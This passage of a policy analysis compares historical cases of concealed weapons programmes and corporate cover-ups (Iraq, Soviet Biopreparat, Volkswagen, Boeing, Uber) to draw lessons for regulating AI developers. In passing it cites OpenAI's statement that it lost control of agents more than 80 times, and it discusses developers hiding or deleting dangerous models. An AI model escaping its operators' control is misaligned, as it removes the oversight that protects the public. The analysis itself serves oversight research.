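In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing Libyan forces after the country's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, violently suppressed an uprising. Rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called the earlier disarmament deal a trick to leave Libya defenceless. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, also called Gaddafi's decision to disarm a mistake. When the American national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, its government reacted angrily.

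Gaddafi's death made an American promise of safety harder to believe, even though NATO did not intervene over anything he had hidden and nobody had promised to keep him in power in return for his centrifuges. Other leaders cared more about how he died than about the terms of the deal. He was a long way from having a bomb in 2003, so it is unclear whether keeping the programme would have saved him. North Korea and Iran already had strong reasons to keep their programmes, and both found the example useful as propaganda, so their statements don't prove that Libya changed either government's plans.

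### South Korea came forward

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. It later acknowledged separating plutonium in the early 1980s. The uranium weighed about 0.2 grams and the plutonium less than a gram, far too little for a weapon, although the scientists had enriched some of the uranium to nearly weapons grade. The government said it hadn't known about the laser experiments.

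South Korea let inspectors visit the sites, take samples and interview the scientists. That November the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of a breach and didn't refer the case to the Security Council. Iranian officials complained of a double standard. The tiny amounts and South Korea's cooperation made a milder response reasonable, but South Korea might have received one anyway because it was an American ally.

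South Korea's admission was only partly spontaneous. In February 2004 the country had brought into force an agreement that required it to declare more and gave inspectors wider access. The inspectors had also been asking about traces of plutonium from an old research reactor. Discovery had become more likely, the likely penalty for confessing was low, and there was nothing to bargain over. Kaplow and Shavell's theory predicts a confession in those conditions.

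### How much each deal achieved

| State and deal | Capability removed or delayed | Did hiding continue or resume? | How the deal ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production stopped for eight years; two large reactors never finished | Yes, by secretly pursuing enrichment | North Korea breached it, the consortium stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors |
| Iran, 2015 | Enrichment and uranium stocks stayed within the limits for about three and a half years | Nobody proved a secret enrichment plant during that time, but questions about past work remained | The United States withdrew, and Iran exceeded the limits about a year later |
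| Libya, 2003 | Almost the whole nuclear programme removed | Inspectors found no new nuclear programme, but Libya had kept some chemical weapons hidden | Libya gave up the programme; NATO helped overthrow the government in 2011 |
| South Korea, 2004 | Experiments with less than a gram of material ended | No later case came to light | There was no deal to end |

Even the Libyan deal, the most successful of the three, did not uncover everything. After Gaddafi fell, the new government declared shells filled with mustard agent that he had never reported. The inspectors learned of them only because the government changed.

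The North Korean and Iranian deals both delayed the nuclear programmes but left the violator with the means to resume. North Korea cut the seals within weeks after its oil shipments stopped. Iran moved more slowly but still had its centrifuges and the people who knew how to improve them. A developer that suspends a dangerous model would be in a similar position, except that it could restart the model in minutes.

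The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. In North Korea, it responded to a real breach by ending benefits that were keeping other dangerous work frozen. Cheating by violators is therefore not the only reason talks fail. A good deal also doesn't necessarily stop a government from hiding things, since North Korea started its second programme while receiving oil under the first agreement.

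These cases can't show how often negotiation succeeds. Governments chose when to negotiate and with whom, and Libya may have disarmed so completely because it was isolated and had achieved so little. The cases also aren't independent, since North Korean and Iranian leaders watched what happened to Gaddafi. The states that matter most to the moral-hazard argument are those that saw a deal and decided to hide something because of it, and any that succeeded wouldn't appear in these records.

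## How do quiet talks compare with open pressure when the hidden programme is hard to verify?

Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration because plutonium and nuclear waste carry traces of how they were made. A biological weapons programme leaves much less to measure. A factory can use the same fermenter for vaccines and anthrax, clean it before an inspection, and regrow a destroyed stock from one vial. AI development is similarly hard to verify, since a data centre that trains a chatbot can also train a model to attack computer networks.

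The Soviet Union and Iraq both hid biological weapons programmes behind civilian work, and senior insiders supplied decisive evidence about each. The United States and Britain confronted the Soviet Union privately but put open pressure on Iraq through inspectors, sanctions and eventually an invasion. Neither approach produced an account of the weapons programme that the two governments believed.

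### Why Washington and London kept quiet

The 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention banned these weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it, and in 1973 created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities.

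Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American and British intelligence gathered much more evidence in the 1980s, but senior politicians took up the matter only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989.

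President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta about five weeks later and didn't mention what Pasechnik had revealed. David Hoffman's essay *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) notes that the two leaders had Germany's future to discuss and that Gorbachev was losing power at home. A public scandal might have helped Gorbachev's opponents. It would also have given American senators a reason to reject the strategic arms treaty that the two countries were negotiating. The American and British ambassadors privately delivered a formal protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990.

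Soviet officials had already argued about what to admit. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim that the country had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry backed down the next day.

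A day after the private protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a memo on the programme. Hoffman considers the memo very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners. The American secretary of state, James Baker, gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, two papers on the subject, and Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David. On 1 August, Shevardnadze's talking points for his reply to Baker still read, "We have no biological weapons."

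### What private pressure achieved

The Soviet government let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in every visit under this arrangement and its successors, describes the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The two sides had spent months negotiating how long the visits would last, where the experts could go and what they could record, and the Soviet authorities used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

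At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were studying smallpox, but their superiors then contradicted them. In Leningrad, staff said enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. A second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, later confirmed the deception. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side.

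The Soviet government also demanded visits in return. In December 1991 its experts toured four American sites, saw derelict equipment from a programme the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed that the Americans had kept a capability in reserve. Kelly thinks this reciprocity kept the process going, but it drew attention away from the Soviet violation.

In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia agreed to open its non-military biological sites to visits at any time. For military sites, the governments promised only to set up working groups to consider reciprocal inspections, the Los Angeles Times reported.

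Yeltsin had also ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. The American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work. In 1993 and 1994, foreign teams visited four Russian sites, one for the second time. At three they found signs of activity since 1975 that didn't fit civilian work, including space for weapon-filling lines. The Russians defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the visitors couldn't enter a suspicious plant next door without giving up one of their other visits.

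Russia never opened the military sites. In April 1996 its foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about the process but got no reply, and nothing further happened. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the US State Department was still complaining more than 20 years later that Russia hadn't documented whether it had destroyed the old weapons items or converted them to peaceful use.

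The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites he knew, and quiet diplomacy also led to the destruction of some equipment at Obolensk. Kelly credits it with encouraging Yeltsin's admission as well. But many of the directors who had run the illegal work kept their jobs. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, treat both Gorbachev and Yeltsin as having failed to end it, according to the outline of a 2013 presentation of their book. A leader's admission may therefore not end a violation, because the leader may not control the people who are still committing it.

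Secrecy also made the issue easier to drop. The Spectator (1993) wrote that the British press had not named Pasechnik until then, more than three years after he defected. Kelly says the hardest task was keeping politicians interested when they had other business with Russia that they were more likely to settle. If voters had known more about the military sites, both Western governments would have had to explain why they had stopped asking to see them.

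### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The United States was much more open about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Reagan administration accused Moscow publicly from 1984 and also complained in private. The Soviet government was still denying the breach in December 1986, when Vitaly Katayev, a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, admitted it in an internal note. George Washington University has published a translation.

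On 31 August 1988 the U.S. government announced that it couldn't conclude new agreements on strategic or space weapons while the radar stood. It also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Soviet Union stopped construction in October and offered to turn the station into a space research centre. The Americans refused. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog by arms-control specialists, recounts that Shevardnadze told Baker the truth privately in September 1989. He admitted the violation publicly the following month and said dismantling the station would open the way to a strategic arms treaty.

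In that speech, Shevardnadze said Soviet foreign policy would now acknowledge mistakes instead of concealing them. Pasechnik defected within days of it, and by the following August Shevardnadze was denying the biological weapons programme to Baker. A general turn towards honesty in Moscow therefore can't explain why he admitted one violation and hid the other.

The American conditions are a better explanation. Washington wouldn't sign a strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, so Gorbachev had to give it up. But in July 1991 Washington signed one without making him give up Biopreparat, even though the biological weapons dispute was unresolved and American experts had returned from the Soviet institutes six months earlier more suspicious than before.

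The radar was also the easier violation to admit. It was one unfinished building, and satellites could photograph it and confirm its demolition. The Christian Science Monitor pointed out that admitting the violation weakened an American argument for building missile defences. The biological programme was spread across dozens of sites, and the Soviet armed forces wanted to keep it.

Publicity may even have delayed the admission. An ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the radar had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract a confession and the Soviets determined not to give one. Meanwhile, the diplomats were privately looking for a more dignified solution. The American memo *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the Soviets could dismantle the radar, salvage some of their investment and join a statement supporting the treaty. Four days before the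 public threat, an American official told his Soviet counterpart over lunch that there would be no joint statement at all unless they resolved the issue, according to a message in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

Krasnoyarsk is therefore weak evidence that public accusation works better than private accusation, because the United States used both. More notably, the United States stuck to one condition and gave the Soviet Union a good reason to meet it.

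### Iraq destroyed its weapons without witnesses

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA would oversee the end of the nuclear programme, and a new body, UNSCOM, would handle the rest. Severe economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had disarmed, but lifting them would take another Council decision, which the United States or Britain could veto.

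Iraqi scientists recommended telling the inspectors everything. But Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who supervised the weapons programmes, decided that Iraq should declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Within weeks, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away equipment that could only have been for nuclear weapons. Iraq denied having a nuclear programme, then admitted it within days. Iraq repeated this pattern so often that American officials called it "cheat and retreat".

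In 1991 Iraq made the mistake of secretly destroying most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved it had done so. It later admitted the destruction but could never fully repair the mistake, because inspectors couldn't establish from burnt and exploded remains how much there had been. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied Iraqi documents and Iraqi officials' private papers, says in a 2023 lecture that by 1992 the inspectors privately thought Iraq no longer threatened its neighbours, though they still couldn't account for all the weapons.

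Iraq denied the biological programme for four years. In May 1995, as UNSCOM's evidence mounted, Saddam's advisers debated whether to admit it. The deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, wanted to, because he thought this would help France and Russia argue for lifting sanctions. Kamel warned that a new confession would make the inspectors reopen every other file. In July they compromised by admitting that Iraq had produced biological agents but denying that it had put them into weapons. Few people could believe that a country had made large quantities of such agents and never tried to weaponise them.

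Kamel fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995 and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. The Iraqi government didn't know how much he would reveal, so it left boxes of documents at a chicken farm he owned and hinted to inspectors to look there. The documents showed that Iraq had filled missile warheads and bombs with biological agents.

UNSCOM had got Iraq to admit to a biological programme a month before Kamel defected. His defection is still often cited as proof that defectors work where inspectors fail, and Vice President Dick Cheney drew much the same lesson before the 2003 war. Kamel also told his UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, according to notes of the conversation that leaked in 2003. He turned out to be right, but the governments that later went to war put far more weight on what he had said about past deception.

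### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq's confession made its position worse. UNSCOM opened a new investigation into how the regime hid things, and asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that revealing more about Iraq's past made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but the Council wouldn't lift them if Iraq kept denying either. A government in this position tends to disclose a little at a time, and each partial disclosure makes the next one less believable.

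Some arithmetic helps to explain why honest statements stop working. Suppose an overseer thinks there is an even chance that a past concealer is still hiding something. Inspectors search and find nothing. If s is the chance that they would have found a hidden programme, the probability that one still exists falls from one half to

(1 − s)/(2 − s)

| Chance that inspectors would find a hidden programme | Probability that one exists after they find nothing |
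|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 44% |

Every time Iraq revealed something inspectors had missed, they had reason to lower their estimate of s. After August 1995, an inspection that found nothing was weaker evidence that Iraq was complying than it had been before, even though Iraq had just become more honest. Iraq could do little to change this by making further statements, since a liar could make the same ones.

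Iraq's leaders also had trouble getting their own officials to cooperate. Braut-Hegghammer found that by 2003 ministers were spending hours pleading with staff to help the inspectors, while some employees had hidden documents in their gardens. Some hoped to sell the documents, and others were waiting for the regime to fall. An inspector who found one of these documents would naturally assume that Saddam had ordered someone to hide it.

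Iraq's caution also backfired because it looked like concealment. When the Security Council demanded a new declaration in November 2002, Iraqi officials removed some historical details they had declared before, because they feared that anything ambiguous would help the case for war. They also told guards at inspected sites not to mention nerve gas. A 2006 CIA review, published by the National Security Archive, faulted the agency's analysts for not looking at events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship".

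### Did Iraq comply only under pressure?

A simpler explanation is that Iraq gave up what it was forced to give up and hid whatever it could. The record of 1991 fits this well. After the war, Saddam first wanted to restart the centrifuge programme, but he changed his mind when the Security Council threatened to renew the fighting. Iraq's admissions usually followed evidence that it couldn't explain away. In November 1998 it promised to resume cooperation after the United States and Britain threatened to attack, although it soon went back on that promise. It readmitted inspectors in 2002 as the United States prepared to invade.

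Reid Pauly examines this explanation in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). The chapter uses recordings of Saddam's meetings that American forces captured in 2003. Pauly accepts that threats and sanctions made Iraq disarm. But he argues that a threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it punishment, and Saddam believed this less and less. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return.

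In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping for relief from sanctions that didn't come. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and in October Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam. He told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them. After four days of American and British air strikes in December, Iraq still refused to let the inspectors back.

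Pressure alone doesn't explain Iraq's behaviour, because the strikes should then have produced more cooperation. Pauly explains the years from 1993 to 1998 better, but he concedes that his theory doesn't explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he had even less reason to expect mercy. Fear of invasion explains that more easily. Pauly also thinks Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, since the governments pressing Iraq never gave it a convincing promise. The two explanations fit together reasonably well. Pressure got Iraq to destroy its weapons, and the lack of any believable reward made it reluctant to account for them fully.

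Another theory is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was still armed. UN inspectors suggested this in 1992, and American investigators returned to it after the invasion. Pauly found no new evidence for it in the recordings.

The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles or active programmes. The cheater's dilemma can explain why Iraq failed to clear itself, but perhaps not why the war happened. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes a continuing dispute between scholars who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and others who think it wanted to extend American dominance. If the second group is right, even a perfect declaration might not have prevented the invasion.

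There may have been better options for dealing with Iraq in the 1990s. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) identifies at least two opportunities to hold Iraq accountable while relieving the suffering that sanctions caused. France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions gradually as Iraq complied. The United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first, so nobody learned whether gradual easing would have led Iraq to disclose the truth sooner. It might also have rewarded Iraq for giving up one secret while it kept another.

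### How far this applies to an AI developer

A developer could easily repeat Iraq's mistake. Suppose it discovers that an unreleased model can help people make a pathogen, panics, and deletes the model and the test results. If an employee later reports what happened, the developer can't prove that it deleted every copy or show how dangerous the model was. Copies of a model's weights are easier to hide than chemical shells. Even an overseer that watched the deletion would know only that those copies were gone. The staff would still know how to train another model, just as Biopreparat's scientists kept their expertise.

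The cheater's dilemma could also affect developers that have hidden nothing on purpose. California's complaint prominently cited OpenAI's statement that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Each additional honest disclosure can make an overseer wonder what else is missing. An incomplete declaration doesn't prove bad faith, because an engineer may withhold embarrassing messages even when executives have ordered full disclosure.

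Overseers will probably depend on insiders as heavily as the British did on Pasechnik, but insiders know only their own part of an organisation. Pasechnik knew the first four Soviet institutes that foreigners visited well, while the military side stayed closed. A member of a developer's testing team might know that a model failed a safety test without knowing what the company told its regulator. Overseers should also listen when an insider's evidence clears the company, and they can do so more safely if they have logs or other witnesses to check it against.

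Trade secrets will also cause trouble. When Russian experts asked to visit two Pfizer sites in America in 1994, the company agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly says the drug industry's angry reaction later contributed to America's decision to reject a draft inspection system for the whole convention. An AI overseer that handles one company's secrets carelessly could likewise turn the rest of the industry against inspection.

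The largest difference is that a company is subject to courts. Nobody could force Russia to open a military laboratory, but a judge can order a developer to hand over records and can punish it for destroying them. Employees can testify under oath without fleeing abroad. A developer can also ask a judge to enforce a settlement that a regulator has broken, whereas Saddam had nowhere to appeal when American officials said sanctions would stay whatever he did. Such a settlement still wouldn't bind other governments.

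Courts also make it less risky to start with a private accusation. The Soviet Union had eight months between the ambassadors' protest and the first visits, and it used them to clean up. An overseer with subpoena power can secure the records before it makes any accusation. It can then threaten to go public, which it can no longer do once it has accused the company openly. This works only while the danger is contained, because potential victims need a warning even if that harms the talks.

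## What happened when regulators settled with companies that had hidden a hazard?

American courts can force a company to open its files, but prosecutors usually settle with large companies rather than take them to trial. Volkswagen hid illegal pollution from American regulators, Boeing hid a change to an aircraft's flight-control software, and Uber hid the theft of its customers' data. All three later admitted it, so their cases show how settlements work when a company is known to have concealed something, whereas knowledge and intent are in doubt in the AI disputes of 2026.

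### Ways to settle

A regulator can settle through a consent order, in which the company agrees to change its conduct, often without admitting that it broke the law. The regulator can seek fines if the company breaks the order. When a judge approves and enforces the terms, lawyers usually call the settlement a consent decree.

Criminal prosecutors have other options. They can accept a guilty plea, which convicts the company and leaves the sentence to a judge. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but don't pursue it while the company pays, cooperates and reforms for a fixed period. If it does all this, they ask the judge to dismiss the charge. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they normally file no charge, so no judge is involved.

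The last two spare the company a conviction, which may matter more to it than the fine. Experts told Fortune (2025) that a conviction could have put Boeing's status as a federal contractor at risk.

Prosecutors can also require a monitor, an outside lawyer or specialist who checks the company's reforms and reports to the government at the company's expense. Law professor Brandon Garrett found in *Too Big to Jail* (2014) that only about a quarter of deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements included a monitor.

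These agreements are a form of conditional engagement, since the company escapes prosecution only while it keeps its promises. This works only if prosecutors notice broken promises and are willing to act on them.

### Volkswagen and the certificates it needed

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements that revealed the difference between test and road emissions. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain it.

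For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for its diesels' high emissions. In December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem. California tested updated cars the following spring and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen had used its discussions with regulators to buy time, and it kept selling new diesels throughout.

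A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a new model year. In the summer of 2015 the EPA and California's regulator made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained its cars' high emissions on the road. On 19 August a Volkswagen employee told California officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. He did so against his supervisors' instructions, according to the facts Volkswagen later accepted in its guilty plea. On 3 September the company formally admitted using software to cheat the emissions tests.

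The regulators got an answer in a few weeks, after failing to get one in a year of discussion. Volkswagen had been able to keep selling cars while the question went unanswered, but once the regulators withheld approval, any delay kept its new models off the market. The regulators also no longer had to prove that the company had cheated, because Volkswagen had to satisfy them that the new cars were clean.

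The threat didn't work by itself. Without California's tests, the recall might have seemed to solve the problem, and the regulators would have had less reason to refuse the certificates. It is also unclear how long the supervisors would have held out if their employee had obeyed them.

Even then, Volkswagen admitted only to the software in its 2.0-litre engines. When the EPA accused it in November of cheating with 3.0-litre engines too, it denied this, then admitted it later that month. The company's general counsel, Manfred Doess, also acknowledged in court that employees kept deleting computer files after the September admission. An overseer that gets a confession by threatening to withhold approval should still secure the records and keep testing.

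Frontier developers don't need a certificate of this kind. Under SB 53 a developer can release a model without the state's approval, so it loses nothing by staying silent until someone acts against it. The European Commission can restrict a model already on the market, but it has to build a case first, whereas the EPA only had to withhold the certificate and wait.

### What Volkswagen paid

In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to civil settlements worth up to $14.7 billion over the 2.0-litre cars. About $10 billion was for buying back cars and compensating their owners, $2.7 billion for reducing pollution elsewhere, and $2 billion for promoting electric vehicles. The company had to fix the cars or take them off the road, and it owed more money if it dealt with fewer than 85% of them by mid-2019, which the government could check by counting cars.

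The criminal case followed in January 2017, when Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties for a scheme involving about 590,000 cars (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). In March, Doess entered the company's guilty plea to three counts, including obstruction of justice, and told the judge that it was pleading guilty "because it is guilty on all three counts" (Fortune (2017)).

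Together these settlements came to as much as $19 billion, or roughly $32,000 per car, about the price of a new one. That is probably far more than Volkswagen gained by cheating, but the prospect of such a penalty hadn't deterred it. When shareholders sued in Germany because Volkswagen hadn't warned them, the company replied that it had expected a modest American fine. It pointed to Hyundai and Kia, which had paid $100 million in 2014 for overstating the fuel economy of more than a million cars, or less than $100 per car.

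The claim is plausible, even though Volkswagen made it to excuse its silence towards investors. It also fits the worry that companies use past settlements to estimate what concealment will cost them. The $19 billion came too late to deter Volkswagen, though it may have deterred other carmakers.

Volkswagen's monitor, the former deputy attorney general Larry Thompson, finished in September 2020 after certifying the company's compliance programme. By then Volkswagen had replaced its chief executive and lost a lot of money, so the programme's success can't be credited to the monitor alone.

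### What Boeing hid

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and these tended to push the plane's nose up in one extreme manoeuvre. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. It told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS could operate only in that manoeuvre, at high speed. Boeing then expanded MCAS to operate at almost any speed, including those around take-off and landing.

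One group at the FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly, and another decides how much training its pilots need. Boeing told the safety group about the expansion but didn't tell the training group. It wanted the training group to require only a few hours on a computer or tablet, because training pilots in a full-flight simulator would cost airlines much more.

The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing dates the start of the concealment almost to the day. On 15 November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX found in a simulator that the MCAS software was operating at low speed. He wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His mistake had been honest until then, but a week later he began concealing what he had found. Boeing sent the FAA his request to delete MCAS from its training report, on the grounds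 that the software worked only outside normal flight, and he repeated the request in January 2017.

The FAA published its report in July 2017 with no mention of MCAS. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. MCAS had activated on both flights. After the first crash, the second pilot, by then Boeing's chief technical pilot, told the FAA that he hadn't previously known about the expansion of MCAS.

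One part of the FAA knew a fact that another part needed. AI regulators could have the same problem where one agency receives incident reports and another seeks penalties, as in California.

### A fine equal to the savings

Boeing and the Justice Department signed the deferred prosecution agreement in January 2021. It totaled $2.51 billion, but the criminal fine was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of that. Another $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines that had lost money when governments grounded the aircraft, and Boeing could count earlier payments toward that amount. The remaining $500 million went to the victims' families.

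Prosecutors fined Boeing $243.6 million, the amount it had saved by avoiding simulator training. The sentencing guidelines allowed them to ask for up to twice as much, but they chose the minimum. A fine equal to the gain deters concealment only if discovery is certain, and even the maximum would deter it only if the chance of discovery was at least one half. Boeing's other losses were much larger, but most of them came from the crashes. A company that hides a hazard and has no accident doesn't have those losses.

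Boeing did not disclose the offence voluntarily, so it got no credit for disclosure. It got partial credit for cooperating, although its response had "frustrated" the investigation for the first six months. Cooperating and accepting responsibility took two points off the score that determines the range of fines. Without that reduction, the minimum fine under the guidelines would have been about $341 million, so Boeing saved around $97 million.

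The terms gave prosecutors a lot of power to punish a breach. They alone would decide whether one had occurred, and if they went ahead with the charge, Boeing could not dispute the facts it had admitted. But they had no independent way to detect a breach. They let Boeing report on its own progress and required no monitor, partly because they thought that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

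The department accepted this arrangement from a company whose record, listed in the same document, included a 1989 conviction over confidential military documents, a 2006 non-prosecution agreement over procurement fraud, and a 2015 civil settlement with the FAA about safety and quality. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which did not concern concealment, also relied heavily on checks inside the company.

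### How the agreement failed

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department was due to end two days later. The department could declare a breach for six months after that, and its *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that it did so on 14 May. The department found that Boeing had failed to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud.

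Officially, the breach concerned Boeing's compliance programme, not the panel. But prosecutors acted only after a conspicuous accident, and the defects they described must have existed for much of the three years in which Boeing was reporting to them. If the panel had held for another year, the charge might well have been dismissed.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve probation and accept a monitor. Many of the victims' relatives opposed the deal as too lenient. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it that December. He objected to the role of diversity policies in choosing the monitor, and to terms that gave Boeing a say in the choice and gave the court only a marginal role. "It is fair to say that the Government's attempt to ensure compliance has failed," he wrote (ABC News, 2024).

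The families had won the argument, but the next deal was more lenient. After President Trump took office, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The department signed the *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) on 29 May 2025.

| Term | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
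| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | Amount left to the judge | A further $444.5 million |
| Spending on compliance and safety | No fixed sum | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |
| Outside check | None | Independent monitor | Consultant retained by Boeing |
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |

The department valued the 2025 deal at over $1.1 billion. The fine is about a fifth of that. The largest part, $455 million, is money Boeing spends on itself, and it can count spending back to July 2024. The breach was therefore expensive for Boeing, but the company again avoided a conviction, more than four years after promising to reform and after failing to do so in the time allowed.

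### The families' case and the department's

Some of the families asked O'Connor not to dismiss the charge. They argued that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction, that the fine was below the maximum, that nobody independent would monitor the company, and that the department had bound itself to the deal before the judge could rule. Their most serious legal argument was that the time limit for prosecution had expired, so prosecutors couldn't bring the charge back if Boeing broke the new agreement.

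The department's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025) argued that the deal secured money and reforms at once and avoided the risk of losing at trial. The department described the total fine, which had reached $487.2 million, as the legal maximum. The families disputed this, and their lawyer, Paul Cassell, had earlier asked for more than $24 billion, based on the victims' losses instead of Boeing's savings.

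The relatives were divided over the deal. Relatives of more than 110 victims supported it, favoured some settlement or did not object. Lawyers for the families of 49 victims reported the "reluctant approval" of 47 of them, who wanted the case to end. One man wrote that his grief returned each time the case came up in court. Other relatives still wanted a trial. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law, said there would be no meaningful accountability without one (Yamat, in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*).

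O'Connor agreed with much of what the objectors said. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he called the risk of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He thought the new agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. But he dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, because the law let him refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or neglected the victims' rights. He did not decide whether the time limit had expired.

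He was persuasive about the trial, but the department had a better answer on supervision. Since the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA had placed full-time inspectors at each of Boeing's major factories, with free access to its staff. They can see more than a consultant who reviews a compliance programme, and Boeing doesn't choose them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing for safety violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence. The inspections seem to be finding problems, though the proposed fine was only $3.1 million.

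The families also complained that the department had kept the 2021 talks from them. O'Connor ruled in 2022 that this broke a law giving crime victims the right to confer with prosecutors, but the families never got a remedy. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that it was too early to grant one, and in March 2026 that the question was moot because Boeing had since broken the agreement. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), Cassell called this a "cruel judicial bait-and-switch". The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026, and its decision took effect in June.

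Private talks between an overseer and an AI developer are often quicker and franker than public ones, but victims of an AI incident could easily learn of a settlement only after it is signed, when they may have no practical way to challenge it.

### Uber hid a second breach while discussing the first

In 2014 an intruder stole data about Uber's drivers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles American consumer protection, began to investigate the company's security. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later two hackers told him about another breach, in which they had taken data on 57 million passengers and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

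Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. It didn't tell the FTC, which was still investigating the company for the same kind of failure. In August 2017 the FTC announced a proposed consent order over the earlier breach, based on facts that had been out of date for nine months.

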